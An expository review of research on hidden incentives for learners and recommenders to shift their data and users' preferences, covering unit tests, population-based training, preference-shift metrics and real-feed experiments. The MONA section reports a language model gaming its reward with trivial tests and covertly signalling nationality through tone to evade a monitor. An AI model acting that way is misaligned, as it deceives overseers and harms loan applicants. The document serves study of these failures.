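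But indifference allows accidental changes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, say that indifference is safe only if the thing the system is indifferent to is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while being pulled in many directions, but they regard proving stability as an open challenge. Tastes may be less stable than beliefs. A feed that aims only for the next click could make its readers impatient with long articles, even if their impatience brought it no extra clicks.

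*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) therefore uses a broader definition, which also counts accidental side effects as incentives for influence. Its example is a system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. Any effect it has on people is a by-product, so there is no instrumental control incentive, but the optimisation still leads to the effect. The broader definition is better for asking whether people will be harmed, but less useful for deciding what to fix, because removing the chain from the diagram prevents deliberate steering but not by-products.

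*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a middle course between indifference and preservation, which limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in any one step. Shifts are measured against how the preferences would have developed under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The reader's new interest in gardening would not count against the recommender, because the friend would have caused it anyway. However, somebody has to estimate what the reader would have come to like under the baseline, which nobody can observe. The limits also leave the incentive in place, because a recommender that gains from a shift would still gain by shifting preferences as far as the limits allow.

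### The hidden test set

An incentive can be present and hidden even when a system has no influence over its data. Krueger and colleagues' example is the test set, the data developers set aside to measure a finished model. A model that had memorised the answers would score perfectly, so there is an incentive to fit the test set as closely as possible. Developers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training. In the diagrams, the answers have what Everitt, Carey and colleagues call value of information, meaning the model would score better if it could see them before deciding. They have no instrumental control incentive, because the model's predictions do not change them.

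This example also shows how a hidden incentive can take effect through model selection. Suppose 100 models guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each will score 50% on average, but the best of them will probably score about 54%. A developer who releases that model has selected it for matching the test answers, even though no model trained on them. A single selection has a small effect, but repeated rounds of copying and varying the winners would keep improving the match.

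### Whether an incentive implies an intention

A recommender's incentive to drive readers away does not establish that it intends to do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can be tested. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

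The recommender that counts both visits fully shows the off-putting article, which is worth 1.3 points. If the safe article were also guaranteed to drive the reader away, it would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 points, and the recommender would show it instead. By this definition, then, the recommender intended the reader to leave. Now suppose the off-putting article gets more clicks, 70% instead of 40%, and the recommender is myopic. It shows that article and loses the reader, but it would show the same article if the reader were certain to leave anyway, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. The data shift in the same way in both cases, but the shift was intended only in the first.

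Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives share a graphical test, but the two are not equivalent. A control incentive depends on what an optimal system could gain from a variable, while intention depends on why a particular system acted as it did, given its own model of the world. The half-weight recommender has a control incentive on the second reader. But it shows the safe article to get the first click, and the reader's return is a side effect.

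It is hard to know how a trained model represents the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to an agent from earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game whose goal is to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still went to the end, so by this test it did not intend to collect the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course.

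The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would be that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their main definition only for an agent that acts optimally under every change to its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

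For a recommender, the test would mean retraining it in a simulation where the unpredictable readers leave no matter what they see. If the retrained version drops the off-putting articles, the readers' departure was probably part of the reason for showing them. This would matter to an operator who wants to stop the shift, because removing the article that annoys readers may be enough if they leave by accident. But if their departure is what raises the score, further training could well find another article that drives them away.

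## Experiments on which training methods bring out the incentive

A recommender trained only on the current click should not learn to drive an unpredictable reader away. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliably such short-sighted training keeps a learner from shifting its own data. They built two tiny environments, called unit tests after the checks programmers run on single pieces of code, and a larger simulation of a news site. In all three, a learner can improve its score in the way the designers intended or by changing the data it will face later. A learner fails a unit test if it learns to change the data.

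The tests evaluate training methods rather than finished models. If a learner doesn't take the shortcut even in such a simple environment, its training method probably hid the incentive.

### A prediction task with a shortcut

In the supervised learning test, the learner predicts two numbers at each step, y₁ and y₂, and receives no input to base its predictions on. Both numbers are random with a mean of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ depends on what the learner did one step earlier:

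- If it predicted 0.5 or less for y₂, the variance of y₁ is now σ².
- If it predicted more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ is now exactly 0.

The loss is the squared error, so predicting 0 for both numbers minimizes the expected loss at any single step. Predicting just above 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the expected loss at that step, the square of the prediction's distance from the mean. It also removes σ² from the expected loss at the next step, so over a long run the shortcut lowers the average loss whenever σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an average loss of 2, and one that always takes the shortcut has an average loss of about 1.25.

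Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the predictions after every step in the direction that would have reduced that step's loss. For y₂, these adjustments point toward 0 on average, and the loss at one step does not depend on how the prediction affects the next step. Learners trained only with this method passed the test.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The reinforcement learning test uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on that move and the present one:

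| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the reward at the present step by 1/2 compared with cooperating, but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that cooperates with probability q has a long-run average reward of (q − 1)/2, which rises from −1/2 if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates.

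Cooperation counts as failure in this test, unlike in most uses of the game. A learner that optimises only its present reward would defect, which is what the test's designers want. Cooperating means accepting a lower reward now for a better situation later, as the recommender does when it drives an unpredictable reader away.

The learner cannot observe its previous move, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. They set the discount factor, the weight on later rewards, to zero. Trained this way, the learner defects and passes the test.

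They also varied a parameter β, the immediate payoff for cooperating, which is −1/2 in the table above. Cooperating has no effect on immediate reward when β is 0 and increases it when β is positive. These versions serve as baselines, because some cooperation might come from randomness or poor optimisation rather than from an incentive to increase later rewards.

### Population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, in which one learning process, the outer loop, adjusts another, the inner loop. They mostly used population-based training (PBT), which tunes hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as how far each nudge moves the parameters. PBT works as follows:

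1. Train several learners in parallel for a fixed number of steps T, called the interval.
2. Score every learner. In the unit tests, the score is the reward or negative loss at the last step of the interval alone.
3. Overwrite the parameters and hyperparameters of the worst 20% of learners with copies from the best 20%.
4. Randomly change the hyperparameters a little and start the next interval.

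The inner loop was as short-sighted as before, and the rewards did not change. Yet learners in large populations often failed both tests, with many predicting above 0.5 or cooperating with their future selves.

Short intervals and large populations made failure more likely. Ordinary training pulls every learner back toward the intended behaviour, and a short interval gives the outer loop more rounds of selection to counteract this. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that strays far from the intended behaviour by chance, and the copying step can then spread that behaviour. Krueger and colleagues ran populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, and found that PBT produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

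PBT also has more influence over the result than most methods for tuning hyperparameters. A method that only chooses the learning rate affects a learner's behaviour indirectly, whereas PBT copies the parameters, so a learner that has come to cooperate passes on its policy intact. Some other kinds of meta-learning may therefore fail less readily.

### How a short-sighted learner comes to cooperate

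Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms, a longer horizon and a correlation between the learner's present policy and its present situation. They ran a control experiment for each, using an algorithm with only that property.

The longer horizon comes from the outer loop, which acts only after T steps. By then, a learner's earlier moves have affected its later rewards. To test this mechanism alone, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over the last T steps. With this loop, the learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

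The length of the interval determines whether cooperating increases a learner's total reward. A learner that cooperates throughout an interval of T steps gives up T/2 in immediate rewards. It gains T − 1 from its earlier cooperation, because the benefit of its last move falls outside the interval. The net gain is therefore T/2 − 1, which is −1/2 if T is 1, 0 if T is 2, and 4 if T is 10.

This can't be the whole explanation, because PBT led to cooperation even when T was 1. Selection then happens after every step, before the benefit of a move can show up in the learner's score. But a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it usually starts from the better row of the table. A steady cooperator scores 0 at each step, while a steady defector scores −1/2. Selection on a single step therefore favours cooperators, even though each of them would have scored higher at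 that step by defecting.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners, all of which cooperate until learner 1 switches to defecting. PBT replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best after every step, and there is no inner loop. They describe the first two steps and expect the pattern to repeat. If one keeps applying the rules, however, the defectors die out:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Selection |
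|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces 2 |

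A learner that starts defecting gains for one step, and then its earlier defection lowers its reward. In a real run, the inner loop keeps pushing learners toward defecting, so the amount of cooperation depends on how quickly selection removes new defectors.

The control experiment for the correlation used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward each action brings and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Here, each estimate was the average reward the learner had received for that action. The learner put no weight on later rewards and chose at random 10% of the time. If both previous moves were equally likely, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly makes one move has usually just made it, so the average for cooperating draws mainly on the 0 in the table and the average for defecting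 draws mainly on the −1/2.

This can produce a cycle. While the learner cooperates, its occasional random defections tend to earn 1/2, so its estimate of the reward for defecting rises until it switches. After its first deliberate defection, each further one earns −1/2, and the estimate falls until the learner goes back to cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs the learner cooperated most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. In the others it settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. These are close to the values of −0.45 and −0.95 that the table implies for a learner that defects 95% of the time. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, although Krueger and colleagues have no proof that it would last forever.

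These failures occurred only from a specially chosen starting point. Without this kind of start, the learners always ended up defecting. Each learner began with an invented memory of having defected twice in a row and received −1/2, and its first real step began as if it had just cooperated. Defecting therefore looked bad from the outset, and the first cooperation earned 0 instead of −1. The experiment shows that correlation alone can sustain cooperation, but it is weak evidence about how often Q-learning would fail in ordinary use.

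Neither mechanism requires the learner to plan. The Q-learner doesn't estimate the future, and it credits an action with whatever reward tends to accompany it, including reward that comes from the situation the learner was already in. This makes it hard to tell from a training method's settings whether it is myopic in practice. REINFORCE and Q-learning both ran with a discount factor of zero, but only REINFORCE reliably defected.

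### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that stops a learner from benefiting from its own earlier moves. They run one copy of the environment per learner and, at every step, move each learner to a different copy in a fixed rotation. If a learner cooperates, the learner that enters that copy next gets the benefit.

Under population-based training (PBT), survival depends on rank, so swapping hurts a cooperator twice. Cooperating lowers the learner's own reward by 1/2 and raises a competitor's by 1. In Q-learning, swapping breaks the link between a learner's policy and its situation, because another learner made the previous move in its current copy of the environment.

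Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the baseline level in both unit tests, and all the Q-learning runs passed. The exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this exception. The cause may be that, with swapping, a learner's reward depends more on the previous occupant's move (a difference of 1) than on its own (a difference of 1/2). A cooperator that follows another cooperator scores 0 and outranks a defector that follows a defector. The luck of whom a learner follows should average out among 1,000 learners, but it could easily determine which of 10 gets copied.

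The remedy also needs several copies of the environment that don't influence one another. If the number of learners exceeds the interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round of selection. This matters little in the unit tests, where a move affects only the next step, but more when changes last. Independent copies are difficult to get outside a simulation. A news site could rotate recommenders among separate groups of readers, but readers in different groups may talk to each other and share articles.

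### A simulated news site

The third experiment uses a simulated news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. Every type of reader has a loyalty, which governs how often such readers visit, and a set of interests, which governs what they click. Each step goes as follows:

1. The simulation draws a reader, with loyal types more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, receives the reader's type and picks an article for the top position.
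3. The reader clicks an article according to their interests, and the recommender trains on predicting that click.
4. The loyalty of that type of reader changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in that kind of article rises slightly, and the simulation rescales its interests so that their overall size stays the same.

The change in loyalty produces covariate shift, and the change in interests produces concept shift. Krueger and colleagues set the rate at 0.03 for loyalty and 0.003 for interests.

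Twenty recommenders trained in parallel, each with its own copy of the same initial readers. Every 10 steps, PBT replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones, leaving the hyperparameters fixed. Companies do something similar, but far less often, when they try several versions of a model and keep the one with the best figures. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials and used the same random seeds with and without PBT.

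The readers changed in both versions because the simulation's rules guarantee it. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests drifted faster and further.

Faster drift alone does not show that PBT revealed an incentive. In this simulation, showing readers what they like makes them more loyal and more interested in the same thing, so a recommender that learns faster will also change its readers faster. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared shift at equal levels of accuracy. Recommenders with PBT caused less shift than those without it below 60% accuracy, and more above 60%. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders could pick up on the incentive.

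Timing might explain the same pattern. Recommenders with PBT pass through the lower levels of accuracy sooner, when readers have had less time to change. They then spend more of the run at high accuracy, while readers keep changing. Accuracy is also partly a result of the shift, because readers with narrow interests are easier to predict. Comparing recommenders with equal accuracy therefore doesn't cleanly separate skill at prediction from influence on readers.

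Context swapping should have helped to separate the effect of faster learning from that of a revealed incentive. With 20 recommenders and an interval of 10, the next round of selection came before any recommender could return to readers it had shaped. Yet swapping did not noticeably reduce the speed or extent of the shift under PBT, and mainly hampered learning in the version without PBT. Krueger and colleagues consider the technique unsuitable here because the copies drift apart, and the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for another. Another possibility is that much of the additional shift came from faster learning, which would have left swapping less to remove. The published results fit either explanation.

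Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. They found similar results with other settings as long as the audience was roughly mixed at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. They conjecture that if interests change too quickly, the task becomes too unstable for the outer loop to exploit.

Anyone who repeats the experiment will also have to resolve a discrepancy in its published equations. The equations rescale each reader type's ten interests to a vector of length 1 and make the probability of a click proportional to e raised to the interest. Even with the most one-sided interests, a recommender could then predict the click only about 24% of the time, well short of 60%. Presumably the simulation used an additional scaling factor, or Krueger and colleagues measured accuracy differently.

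The news site experiment was also meant to confirm that failing a unit test predicts trouble in a larger setting. PBT is the only method that was run in all three environments, so the evidence for this claim comes from one method. Q-learning failed some of the unit-test runs but was not tried on the news site. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommender that explicitly optimises over a long horizon has the incentive even without an outer loop.

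### Applying the tests to language models

The learners in the unit tests start with almost no behaviour, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. That training is myopic, or short-sighted, since each prediction has its own loss. But *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a myopic training goal doesn't guarantee that the model behaves myopically. The assumption that a model's outputs don't affect its training data also weakens once developers train on text that language models have written or influenced.

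*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) conjectures in an appendix that a model could become non-myopic by absorbing functional decision theory from its training. This theory roughly tells an agent to choose as if it were also choosing for every other agent that reasons the same way. A model that followed it might cooperate with future copies of itself by accepting a worse prediction on the present example to make later examples easier, as a learner does in the supervised test when it predicts above 0.5. The appendix offers no evidence that any model reasons this way.

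*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the researchers behind the original tests, proposes testing language models with the prisoner's dilemma. A consequence-blind system does not pursue incentives to influence its environment. The main obstacle is giving a pretrained model the goal that the test needs. The experimenter could describe the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly suggests putting a model in a prisoner's dilemma with itself and asking what it would do.

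The post's preferred test is to fine-tune the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning. If the model still learned to cooperate, the post's author would consider this fairly strong evidence that the model was malign, and would recommend extreme caution, including not deploying it. That inference seems too quick, because the Q-learning result shows that an algorithm with a discount factor of zero can produce cooperation in a learner with no prior goals. An experimenter would first have to check that a blank learner defects when trained with the same fine-tuning method.

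A model might also cooperate because it imitates people who cooperate, or because it plays a character who plans ahead. A reply to the post calls this a central obstacle to such tests. One response is to use material far from the training data, perhaps in an invented language. The test could also err in the other direction. The original paper is probably in the training data, so a capable model might recognise the game and defect to look safe. The post proposes more complex environments to make the test less recognisable, but it reports no results. There seem to be no published results from either unit test on a large language model.

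The experiments closest to the unit tests are in *MONA*, where researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on two-step tasks. What the model writes at step one affects its situation at step two, a feature these tasks share with the unit tests. The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the first step with rewards from the second, with myopic training, which does not. Both versions received the same rewards.

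In one task, the model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns reward for passing those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very simple. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on held-out, high-quality tests. With myopic training, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. The model tried writing very simple tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

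In another task, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model given ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For two applicants with identical finances, one Welsh and one English, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively and then rejected her. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the myopic model's did not.

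The monitor mattered less than one might expect. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model with ordinary training still conveyed the nationality covertly through its tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before their training began. If so, a pretrained model's habits partly determine which shortcut it finds. The unit tests can't show this influence because their learners start untrained.

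Myopic training worked in both of these tasks, but the researchers also found a setup where it failed. They trained the model only on writing the summary, and a separate, frozen copy of a model then read the summary and made the loan decision. The reward for the summary was the quality of that decision. The trained model could not coordinate with its later self, because the decision-maker never changed. It still learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on that signal. The training horizon was still a single step, but the reward for that step depended on the summary's effect on the decision.

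## Recommender systems and the preferences of their users

In the simulated news site, a rule in the program changed readers' tastes. Nobody knows the rule for real people, so an operator has to infer from users' clicks whether a recommender shifts what they like. Carroll and colleagues worked out how to do this before a recommender goes live, and used simulated users to compare training for long-term engagement with short-sighted training. Other researchers have since run large randomised experiments on real feeds, which measure the effects on people but provide much less information about what the training rewards.

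### Predicting a shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues represent a user's tastes at time t as a vector u_t with one entry for each feature of the content. Each item x is a vector of the same length, and the user's engagement with it is the inner product x · u_t, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A user with preferences (0.8, 0.6) for gardening and politics has an engagement of 0.8 with a pure gardening article and 0.6 with a pure politics article. At every step the recommender shows a slate (a list of items), and the user picks one. The slate also changes the user's internal state, which includes their preferences and anything else that affects later behaviour, such as what they expect the feed to offer.

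The operator sees the slates and the user's picks but never the user's preferences. To infer the preferences from the picks, Carroll and colleagues assume a known choice model, which gives the probability that a user with given preferences picks each item. In their model, the probability of picking item x is proportional to how common the item is in the slate times e raised to β(x · u_t), where β measures how consistently the user picks what they like best.

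An assumption like this is hard to avoid. Suppose a reader choosing between a gardening article and a football article picks gardening 73% of the time, and a year later 88% of the time. With β fixed at 1, the gap between the two articles' value to the reader has grown from 1 to 2. But the clicks would be the same if the gap had stayed at 1 and β had doubled. The reader would then like gardening no more than before, but would choose less randomly.

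Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of past slates and the items users picked. At each step, the network predicts the user's next preferences, the choice model converts them into a predicted pick, and training compares that pick with the user's actual one. The network can therefore learn how preferences change without observing them.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they feed the network a user's history, let the new recommender choose the next slate, and sample the user's choice from the network's prediction. They add the simulated slate and choice to the history and repeat. Many such runs give a distribution of the tastes a group of users would end up with.

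A new recommender creates histories unlike those in the training data. Carroll and colleagues hope that a platform's records will cover many different past recommenders, which would reduce this problem. Existing users are another complication, because the old recommender has already shaped their tastes. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating these users' initial preferences from their later clicks, then simulating how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the start.

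### Safe shifts and natural shifts

A forecast of where tastes will go doesn't tell an operator whether the change is bad. Engagement figures don't either, since a recommender could replace all of a user's tastes and still score well as long as the user kept clicking. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad shifts. They name a few "safe shifts", ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be particularly problematic, and flag a recommender whose effects differ a lot from these. The distance between the shift a recommender causes and a safe one is

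D = sum over t of the average of [x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item the user picks under the recommender, u_t is the user's preferences at that time, and u_t^safe is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. The distance is large if the user enjoys the feed now but would not have enjoyed it with the safe preferences.

Suppose the reader with preferences (0.8, 0.6) moves to (0.6, 0.8) after being shown politics articles, and take the initial preferences as the safe ones. Each politics article now brings 0.8 where it would have brought 0.6, which adds 0.2 to the distance. A gardening article shown to the same changed reader adds −0.2. The measure can therefore be zero or negative even when a user's preferences have changed. It captures whether the content suits the person the user would otherwise have been, which is related to how far their preferences have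 moved but not the same.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, a baseline they call very crude because people change their minds all the time without a recommender. The second is "natural preference shifts", ideally the changes a person would go through with access to all content and the capacity to process it. Since no such person exists, they substitute the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that shows random slates.

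### What the simulated recommenders did

Carroll and colleagues ran the test on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe directly. The users' tastes changed according to an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift towards convenient preferences. A user who expects a feed full of politics gains from coming to like politics, but also gives some weight to current tastes.

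Preferences in this simulation are directions on a circle, and users start out near 130°. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°, than in the regions between. A recommender gets more engagement from consistent users, so it gains by shifting preferences toward those two directions. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built in this incentive, and say that not all real settings will have it.

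They then trained a myopic recommender and one that used reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. They also trained penalised versions of both, whose objective added two terms, engagement as judged by the user's initial preferences and by their natural preferences, with equal weight on all three terms. The table gives the totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

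| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The RL recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, using content that users would originally have been indifferent to. It moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. On the sum, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a better proxy for real value, it scored 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which scored 40% worse than the penalised RL recommender.

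The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the RL recommender, but less. The preferences of users who saw random slates stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. Myopic training hides the incentive to shift users, so the myopic recommender influenced them without being driven by that incentive. Training for the long term made the shift much larger, as expected when the incentive is revealed.

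The 40% figure deserves less weight than the comparison between RL and myopic training. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise exactly this sum, so their high scores show that the optimisation worked, but not that users were better off. The penalty also reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a platform might disagree, since 5.28 is about 30% below the 7.49 of unpenalised RL and also below the 5.71 of the plain myopic recommender. The penalty did not stop users' tastes from changing, or the penalised RL recommender's first two figures would be equal.

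All these figures come from training and scoring with the simulation's true rules, which no operator has. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the RL comparison with the learned network instead of the true rules. A penalised recommender trained entirely inside the network's simulation still scored 15.52 under the true rules, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one, so the method works even when the network is fairly inaccurate. When used for scoring, the network overrated the harmful RL recommender. It gave a sum of 8.91 instead of 6.33, and estimated that users' initial and natural selves would both have liked the recommender's content somewhat, when the true values were slightly below zero for one and clearly below zero for the other. It still ranked the penalised version higher.

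Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with a deliberately wrong choice model. It still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference with the true rules, but it predicted clicks less well, so an operator could use the click errors as a warning that the choice model is wrong. This works only if the candidate choice models predict different clicks, and the two explanations of the gardening reader predict the same ones.

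### The dispute over the baseline

Using initial preferences as the baseline has the drawbacks of any attempt to preserve people's tastes. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, still adopt a similar goal, because satisfying users is too easy in their model. When a user with preferences p sees an item q, the preferences become p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable the user is. Preferences therefore move towards items the user likes and away from those the user dislikes.

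In this model, repeatedly showing one mildly liked item works nearly as well as finding the right one. If η is 0.1 and the user's affinity for an item starts at 0.1 on a scale with a maximum of 1, the affinity passes 0.9 after 32 showings. High ratings would then be weak evidence that the recommender had found out what the user liked. Dean and Morgenstern instead try to keep preferences where they began, using an algorithm that chooses a mix of items whose effects on the user's preferences roughly cancel out. The algorithm needs a sufficiently varied catalogue and a good estimate of the initial preferences, which is hard to get because every item shown to learn them also changes them.

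Using natural shifts as the baseline avoids the objection that people's preferences would be frozen, but a random feed still influences its users. What it shows depends on the catalogue, so on a site full of celebrity gossip, a growing taste for gossip would count as natural. Dean and Morgenstern also cite work by Hązła and colleagues on the same kind of dynamics, in a setting where everyone sees the same content. There, even content chosen uniformly at random almost surely splits a population into two opposed camps in the long run. If real people behaved like that, keeping their preferences close to the random baseline would leave them polarised or nearly so.

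Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agree with Carroll and colleagues that undesirable preference shifts should be penalised, but disagree about how to identify them. A change in taste may be welcome even if the recommender caused it. They think the only way to tell is to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them.

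The mushroom case shows how the positions differ. A cookery feed that gradually got him to like mushrooms would count against the recommender on the initial baseline, and on the natural baseline too unless a random feed would have had the same effect. He himself would consider it a service. Ashton and Franklin add that people also care how their preferences change, and usually accept a change through learning more readily than one engineered by someone else. They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent beforehand, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

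That proposal needs a forecast of what a recommendation will do to the user, so it depends on a method like Carroll and colleagues'. It also relies on meta-preferences being more stable than ordinary tastes. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences too, and they don't know how easy that would be. Much would also depend on when users were asked. A person whom a feed has drawn into a conspiracy theory may be glad of it afterwards, so asking after the shift can't settle whether it was welcome. Asking beforehand would avoid this problem, but only for changes the person could imagine.

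Each of these papers also relies on an assumption about how content changes people. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, followed a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple learner tampered with users' preferences once the program included a rule that opposing views polarise people. He went further and rewarded recommenders for moving simulated users' political beliefs, but said his thesis was not meant to prove that this happens now or is even possible yet. Simulations like these show what a learner will do if people respond in a given way, but it takes experiments on people to find out whether they do.

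### Experiments on real feeds

Four recent experiments ran on different platforms and for very different lengths of time. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian video platform that she calls TipTop and gave a random sample of its users random posts instead of a personalised feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to rearrange, replace or add posts in people's feeds according to five algorithms. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube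 and controlled which videos it recommended.

| Experiment | Platform | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra | TipTop, India | 2 million with random posts, 6 million controls | Outcomes over one month |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, United States | 4,965 | About 7 weeks in 2023 |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers | 9,386 | 6 months around the 2024 US election |
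| Liu and colleagues | Imitation of YouTube | 8,883 in four experiments | Sessions of 15 to 30 minutes |

### Exposure and behaviour

Ranking has a large effect on what people see. On X, the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more likely.

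On TipTop, showing people random posts cut the number of toxic posts they viewed by 27%. Most of the drop came from the users who had previously seen the most toxic content, whose exposure fell by 49% from 38 posts a month. Exposure rose by 3 posts, from 10 a month, among those who had seen the least. People also viewed 14% fewer posts overall, so on these averages roughly half of the fall in toxic exposure came from people viewing less.

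Time on the platform fell by 35% under the random feed, which helps in judging the natural baseline, since many people leave such a feed. The users with the strongest taste for toxic content cut their viewing most and said they spent more time on other apps, so their preferences under a random recommender are partly ones they formed elsewhere.

People also acted on their existing tastes. The number of toxic posts they shared fell by 20%, a smaller drop than in the number they viewed, because they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra estimates that 1% less exposure to toxic content leads to 0.16% less sharing of it, and concludes that online behaviour mostly follows tastes people already have. Her estimate comes from a model that treats those tastes as fixed, so it isn't independent evidence that they are fixed.

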